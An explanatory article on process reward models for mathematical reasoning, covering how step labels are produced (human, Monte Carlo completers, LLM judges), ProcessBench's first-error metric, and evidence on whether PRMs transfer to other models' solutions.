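# How well process reward models judge other models' reasoning: evidence from step-level error benchmarks

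## Process reward models and the question of transfer

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model further trained to score each step of a written solution, most often to a mathematics problem. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of several answers, to steer another model as it writes, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A PRM learns from solutions written by particular language models, but developers often apply it to solutions from other models. Cross-model transfer is how well the PRM keeps its accuracy on those other models' solutions.

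*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that set off much of this work, did not test transfer between models. At each scale of experiment, a single fixed model wrote all the solutions used to train and test the PRM. The paper also tested the PRM on new questions from recent Advanced Placement science exams and American mathematics competitions, but the same model wrote the solutions. With the PRM's help, 72.9% of these questions were answered correctly, compared with 63.8% using a reward model trained only on final answers.

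PRMs now score output from many models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used PRMs to choose among up to 128 sampled answers from each of six models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Nobody can train a PRM on the output of every model it will later score, so its users rely on transfer whether or not anyone has measured it.

### Steps, and what a PRM scores

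A reward model scores a language model's output, with higher scores for better output. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies reward models by how often they give a score. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score for the final answer, while a process reward model (PRM) gives one for each reasoning step.

In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose a model calls the numerator x, sets up x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, gets 5x = 2(3x − 7), then writes 5x = 6x − 7 and concludes that x = 7. In training, an ORM learns only that this solution is wrong and has to infer why from many such labels. A PRM learns that the steps are correct through 5x = 2(3x − 7) and that the next one is wrong.

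Labels for an outcome reward model (ORM) are easy to produce, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. This check also passes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which are common on hard problems. For *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, doctoral-level mathematicians checked solutions line by line. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a flawed step in 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 51.8% for Omni-MATH (olympiad problems).

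Reasoning has no natural unit, so experimenters decide what counts as a step, usually by splitting the text at some symbol. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line. Zheng and colleagues first split solutions at double line breaks, but found that some models used them after every short remark while others put several steps in one long paragraph. They therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. This made step lengths more uniform across the benchmark, but it also removed one difference between models' solutions, so a PRM given the same models' raw output may face a bigger shift from its training data than it does on the benchmark.

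To compare whole solutions, users must combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Four steps at 0.9 each come to 0.66, while three at 0.95 and one at 0.2 come to 0.17, so a single low-scoring step can greatly reduce a solution's score. In best-of-N selection, the user samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. In a step-by-step search, the PRM scores partial solutions, and the model continues only the most promising. PRMs are also used in reinforcement learning, where the step scores serve as rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a review from August 2026, describes them as a source of partial credit in this setting, since checking the final answer gives only sparse feedback.

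### Where language models enter

In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues built one of the most widely used PRMs. Its history shows how many language models can contribute to a single PRM.

They began with mathematics problems whose answers they knew. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) wrote the solutions, and these models are called the training generators. LLemma-7B, acting as the completer, then continued each partial solution eight times. The label of a step depended on how often these continuations reached the known answer.

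Wang and colleagues trained several models to predict the labels, including Mistral-7B, which became the PRM they released. The model that researchers turn into a PRM is called its backbone. According to the public model card for *Math-Shepherd*, the input is the question followed by the solution, with a special tag after each step, and the PRM's score for a step is read off at its tag. The last model involved is the test generator, which wrote the solutions that the PRM scores. ProcessBench has twelve test generators, all Qwen and Llama models released in 2024, after Wang and colleagues had made their training data.

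A completer is only one way to label steps. The literature has three basic ones:

- People read a solution and mark each step as right or wrong. This is slow and expensive, and OpenAI's PRM800K is the main public example.
- In Monte Carlo labelling, a completer continues the solution from a given step several times, and the share of continuations that reach the known answer becomes the basis of the label. It needs no human readers, only problems with known answers.
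- A judge is a language model that researchers prompt to read a solution and mark the steps as right or wrong. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave this job to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

The phrase "trained on one family's solutions" is ambiguous. It should mean that the family supplied the training generator, but people also use such phrases when the family supplied the completer, judge or backbone. Model names add to the confusion. The released *Math-Shepherd* PRM has "mistral-7b" in its filename because Mistral-7B is its backbone. *Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral-Data*, from the open-source project RLHFlow, has a Llama backbone and was trained on solutions written by Mistral. RLHFlow marks this PRM's results on solutions from a DeepSeek model "OOD", for out of distribution. The label refers to a change of generator,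 since the backbone is the same in every row of the results.

| PRM | Training generator | Source of the step labels | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released PRM from *Math-Shepherd* | Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters | Completer: LLemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
| RLHFlow's PRM on Mistral data | Mistral | Completer, after the *Math-Shepherd* method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, from Zheng and colleagues | A fine-tuned GPT-4 | People | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
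| Judge-labelled PRM from Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2-Math-Instruct | Judge: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because Qwen models fill all three roles and also wrote many of ProcessBench's test solutions. Such a PRM could do well there because the solutions resemble its training data, because its training labels are good, or because its backbone was already strong at mathematics.

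The backbone can matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen backbone on the *Math-Shepherd* data, about 440,000 examples, and it scored 62.5 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where the released Mistral-based PRM scores 47.9. Averaged over all four parts of the benchmark, however, the Qwen-based PRM scores lower, at 28.9 against 31.5. Both PRMs used the same training solutions and completer, but the two teams' training recipes may have differed, so the backbone may not account for the whole gap.

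A PRM can do badly on a new generator's solutions for two reasons. Its training labels may depend on the abilities of the completer or judge that produced them, which makes them a poor guide to whether a step is correct. Zheng and colleagues suspected this kind of problem when the open-source PRMs scored poorly on their benchmark. Or the labels may be good, but the new solutions may differ from the training solutions in layout, wording or typical mistakes. Better labels would help with the first problem, and training on solutions from a wider range of generators would help with the second. A low score alone is not enough to tell which problem caused it.

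### Locating the first error

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions. For each one, the PRM has to give the position of the earliest flawed step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues number steps from 0 and use −1 for a solution without errors. They stop at the first error because later steps are hard to classify. In the fraction example, x = 7 follows correctly from the incorrect equation 5x = 6x − 7, so that line could reasonably be labeled either right or wrong.

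To turn a PRM's scores into the position of the first error, experimenters choose a threshold and take the earliest step that scores below it. If no step does, they count the solution as judged correct. Some PRMs output a verdict of right or wrong for each step and need no threshold. For two PRMs from the developer Skywork that do need one, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and used it for the other three parts. Choosing the best threshold separately for each part raised the larger Skywork PRM's score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 22.9 to 27.1, which is still low.

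Two percentages come out of this. Error accuracy is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM locates the first error exactly; if it raises the alarm one step too early or too late, that counts as a miss. Correct accuracy is the share of sound solutions that it accepts as sound. ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With e for error accuracy and c for correct accuracy:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ec}{e + c}$$

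On the GSM8K part of the benchmark, the released *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which Zheng and colleagues list as Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, located the first error in 67 of 207 flawed solutions (an error accuracy of 32.4%) and accepted 177 of 193 sound ones (a correct accuracy of 91.7%). The harmonic mean of the two accuracies is 47.9%.

An ordinary average of the same two numbers would be 62.1, which overstates the performance of a PRM that misses two errors in three. The harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller number, so it is low whenever either accuracy is low. A PRM that accepts every step has a correct accuracy of 100 and an error accuracy of 0, so its ordinary average is 50 and its F1 is 0.

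Zheng and colleagues also tested critic models, which are general language models prompted to find errors without any special training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted every sound GSM8K solution but located only 7.7% of the errors, for an F1 of 14.3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite fault, accepting only 6.2% of sound solutions and scoring 10.9, although it located more errors than the *Math-Shepherd* PRM did. Accepting every sound solution would raise that PRM's F1 by only one point, to 48.9, whereas ten more points of error accuracy would raise it to 58.0. Two PRMs with the same F1 can therefore have quite different faults, so it helps to look at both accuracies before reading much into the F1.

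### PRM800K

Many PRMs are trained on PRM800K, the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues published with their paper. All its solutions came from one generator, a version of GPT-4 that the team had trained to write each step on a single line. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Their instructions defined a neutral step as reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. The body of the paper describes neutral steps a little differently, as ambiguous ones, including steps that are subtly misleading or technically valid but a poor idea. Anyone who trains a PRM on the data must decide how to treat neutral steps, and Zheng and colleagues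 counted them as correct.

The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Before the main phase, each had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, they stopped at the first negative step.

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed human labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current PRM scored highly, because they expected to learn most from mistakes the PRM had missed. The labelled solutions are therefore not a random sample of what the generator wrote. Only 14.2% of them end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the individual steps are correct.

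No completer or judge model helped label PRM800K. If a PRM trained on it does badly on another model's solutions, a completer's ability cannot be the reason. Unfamiliar solutions become a more likely explanation, as do harder problems and ordinary labelling mistakes. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K differ from those that open models write.

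## Why step labels can depend on the model that produced them

Zheng and colleagues suspected that bad labels caused the open-source PRMs' poor scores on ProcessBench, and they raised two objections to Monte Carlo labelling. First, the labels depend on the model that generates the solutions, so they may be unreliable for steps that another model wrote. Second, models often reach the right answer through flawed steps, so a right answer is weak evidence that the steps were sound. The researchers supported the second objection with counts from their benchmark but ran no experiment to test the first.

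### What a Monte Carlo label measures

Take a question and the first t steps of a solution. The completer writes K continuations from that point, which end in the answers a₁ to a_K, and the known answer is a\*. The soft label for step t is the share of continuations that reach the known answer:

$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The term after the sum is 1 when an answer matches and 0 otherwise. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues defined both labels in *Math-Shepherd* and trained their PRM on the hard one, with K = 8, because it worked with standard training code unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also used eight continuations, and discarded every step after the first one labeled 0.

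Wang and colleagues took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program rates a position by trying out many ways the game could continue. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and accepted that some labels would be wrong as a result.

The fraction problem from the previous section shows that a step's potential can differ from its correctness. The solution goes wrong when it turns 5x = 2(3x − 7) into 5x = 6x − 7. A careful completer that continues from the wrong line may notice the mistake, write 5x = 6x − 14 and finish with x = 14. If it does so once in eight attempts, the wrong line gets a hard label of 1. A weak completer that always expands the bracket incorrectly will fail every time from 5x = 2(3x − 7), so that correct line gets a 0.

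Let p be the chance that the completer reaches the known answer from a given partial solution. The soft label estimates p, with a standard error of at most 0.18 when K is 8. The hard label equals 1 with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

In both formulas, a step's correctness affects its label only by changing p, which also depends on the problem's difficulty and the completer's ability. Drawing more continuations gives a better estimate of p but does not make p a better measure of correctness.

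In reinforcement learning, a value is an estimate of future success from a given point. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a value model, which predicts how likely a solution is to end in the right answer, from a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct. By this account, training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels turns it into a value model for the completer. A step's value depends on which model continues from it, even though its correctness does not.

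### A worked example with two completers

Suppose a hard problem has two partial solutions, one ending in a sound step and the other in a flawed step. A weaker and a stronger completer each label both steps with K = 8. The success rates below are made up for illustration.

| Last step | Weaker completer succeeds | Chance of label "right" | Stronger completer succeeds | Chance of label "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
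| Sound | 5% | 34% | 50% | over 99% |
| Flawed | 2% | 15% | 30% | 94% |

The weaker completer marks the sound step as wrong with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The stronger one marks the flawed step as right with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. So the weaker completer usually labels both steps wrong, and the stronger one usually labels both right. A PRM trained on the weaker completer's labels would learn to score sound steps on hard problems too low, and one trained on the stronger completer's labels would learn to score flawed steps too high.

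With more continuations, a completer rejects fewer sound steps but accepts more flawed ones. At K = 64, the weaker completer would wrongly reject the sound step only 4% of the time, but it would accept the flawed step 73% of the time, up from 15%. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, the hard labels agreed with theirs on 86% of the steps at K = 4, but agreement fell as K grew. They suspected that flawed steps were being labelled correct.

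A stricter threshold rejects more sound steps. If a step needed four successes out of eight, the flawed step would pass only 19% of the time with the stronger completer, but the same rule would reject 81% of sound steps from which a completer succeeds 30% of the time. When a sound step and a flawed step have the same p, no threshold can tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million training examples. Results worsened as the threshold rose, both on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection, so they kept the most lenient rule. In their experiments, rejecting sound steps apparently did more harm than accepting flawed ones. Their completers all came from the Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct family, and the relative harm of these errors could differ for a completer that is much weaker or stronger relative to its problems.

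### Right answers from flawed steps

The flawed-steps objection rests on the correct-answer solutions in which ProcessBench's annotators found an error. Between the extremes of GSM8K and Omni-MATH, their share rose steadily with the difficulty of the problems:

| Part of ProcessBench | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
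| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

Zheng and colleagues broke these figures down by generator and found that no model had a notably higher rate than the others and that the rate rose with difficulty for all of them. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked a separate sample of correct-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and saw the same trend. The exact percentages are less certain because Zheng and colleagues balanced their sample to keep the weakest and strongest models from dominating it, and they discarded about 30% of all solutions because the annotators could not agree.

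In each of these flawed solutions, a model made an error and still reached the right answer. The percentages do not directly measure how often models recover from errors, but a low recovery rate is enough to produce them. Suppose nine in ten of a model's attempts at olympiad problems contain an error, and all the error-free ones end in the right answer. If 51.8% of its correct answers come from flawed solutions, it recovers in about 12% of its flawed attempts. At K = 8, a step with a 12% chance of success gets the label "right" 64% of the time.

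Some errors do not make a wrong final answer more likely. ProcessBench's annotators counted missing justifications as errors, along with wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts. If a solution states something true without proving it, a model completing it can still reach the right answer every time, so sampling more continuations will not reveal the error.

### Labels from real completers

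In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much Monte Carlo labels differ from human ones. They had four small Qwen and Llama models continue the ProcessBench solutions, with eight continuations per step. The first step from which no continuation succeeded was the predicted error location, which they compared with the one human annotators had marked. They call a prediction that comes too early an underestimate of the solution, and one that comes too late an overestimate.

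Ding and colleagues report a noise rate of 56.2% for labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% for labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. These rates are not directly comparable with the 86% agreement in *Math-Shepherd*, because Wang and colleagues scored single steps, while Ding and colleagues checked whether the labels put the error in a whole solution in the right place. If each label were right 86% of the time, independently of the others, all the labels in a five-step solution would be right only 47% of the time.

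Wang and colleagues also tested under easier conditions, because GSM8K is the easiest part of ProcessBench and their best completers had trained on the questions they were labelling. When they removed the 160 test questions from a completer's training data, its labels differed much more from the human labels. They concluded that a completer should learn the questions beforehand, which developers can arrange for their training problems.

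The two completers have similar noise rates, but their errors are distributed differently across questions. Ding and colleagues had each model attempt every question 16 times from scratch and used its success rate to measure how well it could handle the question. For all the models, early predictions were concentrated on questions the model rarely solved. The Qwen model's late predictions were concentrated on questions it usually solved, because it often repaired the error and carried on. The Llama model's late predictions were spread more evenly. Most late predictions on questions a model handled well were only a step or two off.

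Ding and colleagues conclude that labels are least noisy when the completer's ability matches the difficulty of the problem. A completer that is too weak fails from every step, and one that is too strong succeeds from every step. They use this finding to choose and reweight training examples. Their comparison with human labels shows that the choice of completer affects the labels, but not how much the label errors affect a trained PRM. A PRM learns from many thousands of labels, so some of the random errors may cancel out, but there is no reason to expect this of errors that always fall on hard problems or always on easy ones.

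### Unfamiliar solutions

A PRM can transfer poorly to solutions unlike those it was trained on, even when every training label is correct. Wang and colleagues gave this explanation for one of their results. When PRMs picked among up to 256 solutions to each MATH problem, written by a fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B, a PRM trained on their automatic labels did better than one trained on PRM800K. They thought the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were too different from the LLaMA ones, but they also noted that their dataset was four times larger. The experiment changed the solutions, the labels and the amount of data together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

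The two problems are easy to confuse because one model often serves as both generator and completer. Zheng and colleagues describe the labels as tied to the model that generates the solutions, but a Monte Carlo label depends on the completer. In *Math-Shepherd*, the training generators and the completer were different models. Ding and colleagues used the same model in both roles to build their training data, for convenience. When one model fills both roles, either problem could explain why a PRM fails on a new generator's solutions.

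The difference also affects what counts as a transfer failure. Bad labels should hurt a PRM's ProcessBench score even on solutions from its own training generator, because the benchmark compares its verdicts with human ones. Unfamiliar solutions should hurt it only when the generator changes. Controlled comparisons can therefore tell the two apart:

| Comparison | If the completer's labels are the problem | If unfamiliar solutions are the problem |
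|---|---|---|
| Test the PRM on its own training generator's solutions | The score is already low | The score is high |
| Keep the training solutions but replace the labels with human ones | The score rises | The score barely changes |
| Add training solutions from more generators, labelled by the same completer | The score barely changes | The score rises on solutions like the added ones |
| Change only the completer | The errors change | The errors stay much the same |
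| Train on human labels and test on new generators | The PRM does well | The score drops |

The kind of mistake a PRM makes is another clue to its cause. A PRM trained on labels from a weak completer should flag errors too early and reject sound solutions to hard problems, which lowers its correct accuracy. One trained on labels from a strong completer should find errors late or miss them, which lowers its error accuracy. Unfamiliar solutions could cause either kind of mistake.

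Falling scores on harder problems are consistent with both worse labels, because completers fail more often on these problems, and longer solutions. Flawed solutions in ProcessBench average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, so a PRM trained on short solutions is tested on longer ones for the same kinds of problems where its labels are likely to be worst.

### When a value estimate is good enough

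The hard label works well when sound steps usually lead to the answer and flawed ones almost never do. For it to be right 95% of the time at K = 8, the completer must succeed from sound steps at least 31% of the time and from flawed steps no more than 0.6% of the time, or about once in 150 attempts. Capable completers easily meet the first requirement on problems they know, but a completer that checks its work will often exceed the 0.6% limit.

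Completer-dependent labels may also do little harm when the PRM only chooses among finished answers, because the user wants the right answer and may not mind a flawed step. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels should then score a solution by its last step. Multiplying the step scores makes little sense if each one already estimates the chance of final success. In their tests, last-step scoring beat the product and the minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but did worse for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. The released *Math-Shepherd* PRM was an exception. Averaged over seven test sets, its best-of-8 accuracy was 64.1% with the last step, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum.

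A value estimate could guide step-by-step search better than a correctness score, because search depends on picking the partial solution most likely to lead to a correct answer. A step can be correct but useless, like the neutral steps in PRM800K, or it can start a method that the model cannot finish. A perfect correctness score would rate such steps highly, while a value estimate would rate them low. Zhang and colleagues make this argument but did not test a value model. They used their own 72-billion-parameter PRM to pick the best of eight candidates at each step. This reached an average accuracy of 66.6%, against 66.5% for an outcome reward model that chose among eight complete answers.

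The argument holds only if the value measures how likely the searching model is to succeed. If a Llama model supplied the continuations and a Qwen model is writing the solution, the PRM's scores estimate how well the Llama model would do from each point. A weak completer's scores could steer a strong model away from methods it could have finished. Labels that mark correctness avoid this problem because a step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues from it.

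Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, takes the value view further. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, argues that a reward model's score partway through a response should equal the final score it expects, given the text so far:

$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x, y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\,\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the full response and y₀..ₖ is the part written so far. Nikulkov states that this expectation depends on the model that writes the rest of the response and does not capture "intrinsic prefix quality". The training method adds two penalties to the usual reward model loss. One pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, as Monte Carlo training does for value models, and the other pulls it towards the next score.

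In these experiments, ordinary reward models did not behave like value functions. Halfway through two responses, they scored the better one higher only 48% to 60% of the time. With the added penalties, this rose to as much as 88.9%. A version trained on mathematics without any step labels averaged an F1 of 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 43.2 of the best rival trained only on outcomes.

One of Nikulkov's examples suggests why a value estimate can still help find errors. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as the later numbers came out right. The sudden fall marks the error better than the level of the score does. A completer's strength affects the level at every step, so it may distort the changes between steps less than the level itself, though the effect won't necessarily cancel out.

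Nikulkov also tested whether value estimates stay useful when the model that continues the text changes. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, normally needs a reward model and a separate value model that keeps learning as the trained model changes. A single frozen model did both jobs with comparable validation scores, and it cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. The frozen estimates therefore remained useful as the trained model's output moved away from the text they had been fitted to. That shift is probably small compared with a switch from one model family to another, and the training prompts were general instructions, so the result is little evidence of how well a Monte Carlo PRM would judge another family's mathematics.

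## Human, Monte Carlo and judge labels compared under one setup

Ding and colleagues measured how often Monte Carlo labels differ from human ones, but not how much the difference affects a trained PRM. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect. They trained one backbone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four sets of labelled solutions and scored the resulting PRMs on ProcessBench. They published a peer-reviewed version that July.

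### Four training sets, one backbone

A language model normally ends in a layer that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The researchers replaced this layer with two small layers that together output a single score, and trained the model to classify each step as right or wrong at the step's last token. The PRMs differed only in their training data.

| Training set | Who wrote the solutions | Who labelled the steps | Examples | Average F1 |
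|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data | Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters | Completer: LLemma-7B | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Qwen solutions, Monte Carlo labels | Qwen2-Math-Instruct | Completer: Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Qwen solutions, judge labels | Qwen2-Math-Instruct | Judge: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| PRM800K | A GPT-4 model | People | 264,000 | 56.5 |

PRM800K produced the best PRM with the fewest examples. Its 264,000 are what remained after the researchers removed overlap with the test problems.

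For the judge labels, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the problem and the solution with its paragraphs numbered, but not the known answer. They prompted the judge to analyse each paragraph in order, recalculating where that helps, and to stop at the first error. The judge then had to explain the error, suggest a correction and give an overall verdict of "Incorrect". The last paragraph it analysed is therefore the one where it found the error.

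Judge labels depend on how well the judge spots mistakes, not on how often a completer reaches the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that the same Qwen model, prompted as a critic on ProcessBench, accepted more than 90% of the sound solutions in every part of the benchmark but located only 38.7% of the errors on OlympiadBench and 36.6% on Omni-MATH. Its average F1 was 61.2.

Asking a judge several times can improve its labels. In *ScalePRM* (2025), researchers labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the judge's labels. A single pass by the judge agreed with them on 76% of the steps, and a vote across several passes agreed on 89%. When the researchers trained PRMs on a Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct backbone, voted labels gave an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 66.4 for labels from a judge that also saw the reference answer. They argue that the reference answer misleads the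 judge into passing flawed steps whenever the final answer is right. The gap in F1 is small, and the hand check does not test this explanation because it compared voting only with a single pass.

### Scores by problem set

The averages conceal large differences between easy and hard problems. Each cell below gives the F1, followed by the error accuracy and correct accuracy.

| Training set | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
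|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data | 62.5 (46.4, 95.9) | 31.6 (18.9, 96.6) | 13.7 (7.4, 93.8) | 7.7 (4.0, 95.0) |
| Qwen solutions, Monte Carlo labels | 74.0 (62.3, 91.2) | 47.3 (35.2, 71.9) | 19.4 (12.7, 41.3) | 19.8 (12.1, 54.4) |
| Qwen solutions, judge labels | 60.9 (44.0, 99.0) | 49.5 (33.5, 94.8) | 39.4 (24.7, 97.1) | 36.1 (22.3, 95.4) |
| PRM800K | 68.2 (53.1, 95.3) | 62.6 (48.0, 90.1) | 50.7 (35.7, 87.3) | 44.3 (29.8, 86.3) |

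On grade-school problems, Monte Carlo labels on Qwen solutions produced the best PRM, nearly six points ahead of the one trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, the same PRM scored only 19.4, while the human-labelled PRM scored 50.7. The human labels come from PRM800K, which contains only MATH problems, so the human-labelled PRM had to generalize to harder problems, and it did so better than the others.

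The two Monte Carlo PRMs failed on olympiad problems in opposite ways. The one trained on Qwen solutions rejected 59% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, which would be expected if the completers often failed to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard training problems. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepted almost every error-free solution but located only 7.4% of the errors. Monte Carlo data sets can therefore have quite different faults, and results for one completer and one set of problems may not hold for another.

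The PRM trained on judge labels was too lenient, much like its judge. On OlympiadBench, the PRM accepted 97.1% of error-free solutions and located 24.7% of errors, while the judge accepted 92.6% and located 38.7%.

Chance could account for some of the smaller gaps, such as the 2.2-point gap in F1 between judge and Monte Carlo labels on MATH. The 20-point gap on OlympiadBench is much too large to be noise in the test set. OlympiadBench has 661 flawed solutions, so an error accuracy of 35.7% has a standard error of about two points.

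### Labels or generators?

ProcessBench contains no solutions from a GPT model. By the counts that Zheng and colleagues give for each generator, eight Qwen models wrote 2,334 of its 3,400 solutions (69%), and four Llama models wrote the rest. Yet the PRM trained on GPT-4 solutions beat those trained on Qwen solutions by 10 and 16 points. This suggests that how the steps were labelled mattered more than whether similar models wrote the training and test solutions.

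The experiment supports only part of this reading. With three sources of solutions and three ways of labelling them, there are nine possible training sets, and Zhang and colleagues trained on four:

| Solutions written by | Monte Carlo labels | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models of 7 and 13 billion parameters | 28.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2-Math-Instruct | 40.1 | 46.5 | – |
| A GPT-4 model | – | – | 56.5 |

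Only the Qwen row compares two PRMs that differ just in their labels. In that row, judge labels raised the average by 6.4 points, with gains of 20.0 on OlympiadBench and 16.3 on Omni-MATH and a loss of 13.1 on GSM8K. Since both PRMs trained on the same solutions, unfamiliar test solutions cannot explain these differences. Which kind of label is better depends on the difficulty of the problems.

The human-labelled PRM's lead over the judge-labelled one is harder to interpret because PRM800K differs from the Qwen set in its problems and solutions as well as its labels, and any of these could have helped. Lightman and colleagues chose most of the PRM800K solutions because they contained convincing mistakes, which may have made them better training examples whoever labelled them. Training the same backbone on PRM800K solutions labelled by the Qwen judge would isolate the effect of the labels.

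Another run by Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether it helps to train a PRM on solutions from the models it will judge. In preliminary trials, they collected six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 questions, or at least 3 million in total, from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-Math-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. The two Qwen2.5 models also wrote 768 (23%) of ProcessBench's solutions, while Qwen2-Math-Instruct, which wrote the 860,000 solutions in the main comparison, wrote none. With Monte Carlo labels, the PRM trained on the larger set averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 40.1 for the one trained on the smaller set.

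The much larger preliminary set brought no further gain, which casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that Monte Carlo labelling keeps improving with more data. They infer this from the gap between 28.9 and 40.1, but the two sets being compared differ in generator and completer as well as size.

Some of the other differences between the sets should have put PRM800K at a disadvantage, since it is small and has no grade-school problems. The backbone, most of the test solutions and the judge also came from the Qwen family. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote 254 of the test solutions itself. These links should have helped the Qwen-written sets more than PRM800K, so they are unlikely to explain why PRM800K came out ahead.

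The same Qwen model also re-split all the test solutions into steps, which may have helped the GPT-4-trained PRM by making their layout more uniform. The 56.5 is therefore evidence that a PRM can carry over to other models' reasoning when the steps have been re-split this way, but weaker evidence that it can do so for solutions in their original layout.

### Consensus filtering

Monte Carlo labelling and judging tend to go wrong for different reasons. A completer may fail from a sound step because the problem is hard, or recover from a flawed one, whereas a judge may simply overlook an error. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to filter their data:

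1. They generate several solutions to a question with a known answer and split each at double line breaks.
2. Monte Carlo labelling puts the error at the first step from which none of eight continuations reaches the known answer.
3. The judge reads the same solution without the known answer and marks the first error it finds.
4. If the two methods agree on the location, the solution stays in the training set. If they disagree, the researchers discard it.
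5. The PRM trains on the remaining solutions, with a label of 1 for each step before the error and 0 for the erroneous step. Later steps are left out.

About 40% of the 860,000 examples remained after filtering. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on this subset did far better than one trained on the full set with Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on the full set with judge labels. The three PRMs' results hardly differed in best-of-8 selection.

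A made-up example shows how filtering for agreement improves the labels. Suppose Monte Carlo labelling locates the error correctly in 50% of solutions, the judge does so in 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right on 30% of solutions. If 40% survive the filter, the other 10% are solutions where both chose the same wrong step. So 75% of the surviving solutions have the right label, compared with 50% under Monte Carlo labelling alone.

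The labeling mistakes that the filter misses are probably not random. Two methods that both go wrong are more likely to agree that a solution has no error than to pick the same wrong step. A flawed solution can therefore pass the filter as error-free if the completer recovers from the error and the judge overlooks it. The completer and the judge are both Qwen models, which may make shared mistakes more common. The filter probably also removes more solutions to hard problems, where the two methods are more likely to disagree.

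Filtering also changes which solutions the PRM is trained on. When a solution reaches the right answer through a flawed step, completions from that step will often reach it too, so Monte Carlo labelling tends to find no error. If the judge flags the step, the two labels disagree and the solution is removed from the training set. The PRM then isn't trained to accept such steps, but it also gets fewer examples of them labelled as wrong.

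### Hard labels, soft labels and thresholds

Zhang and colleagues also compared hard labels with soft ones. In the preliminary trials, both gave an average F1 of 40.2. The two then performed about equally well on 3 million examples, but on the 1.5 million left after consensus filtering, hard labels did much better, both on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection.

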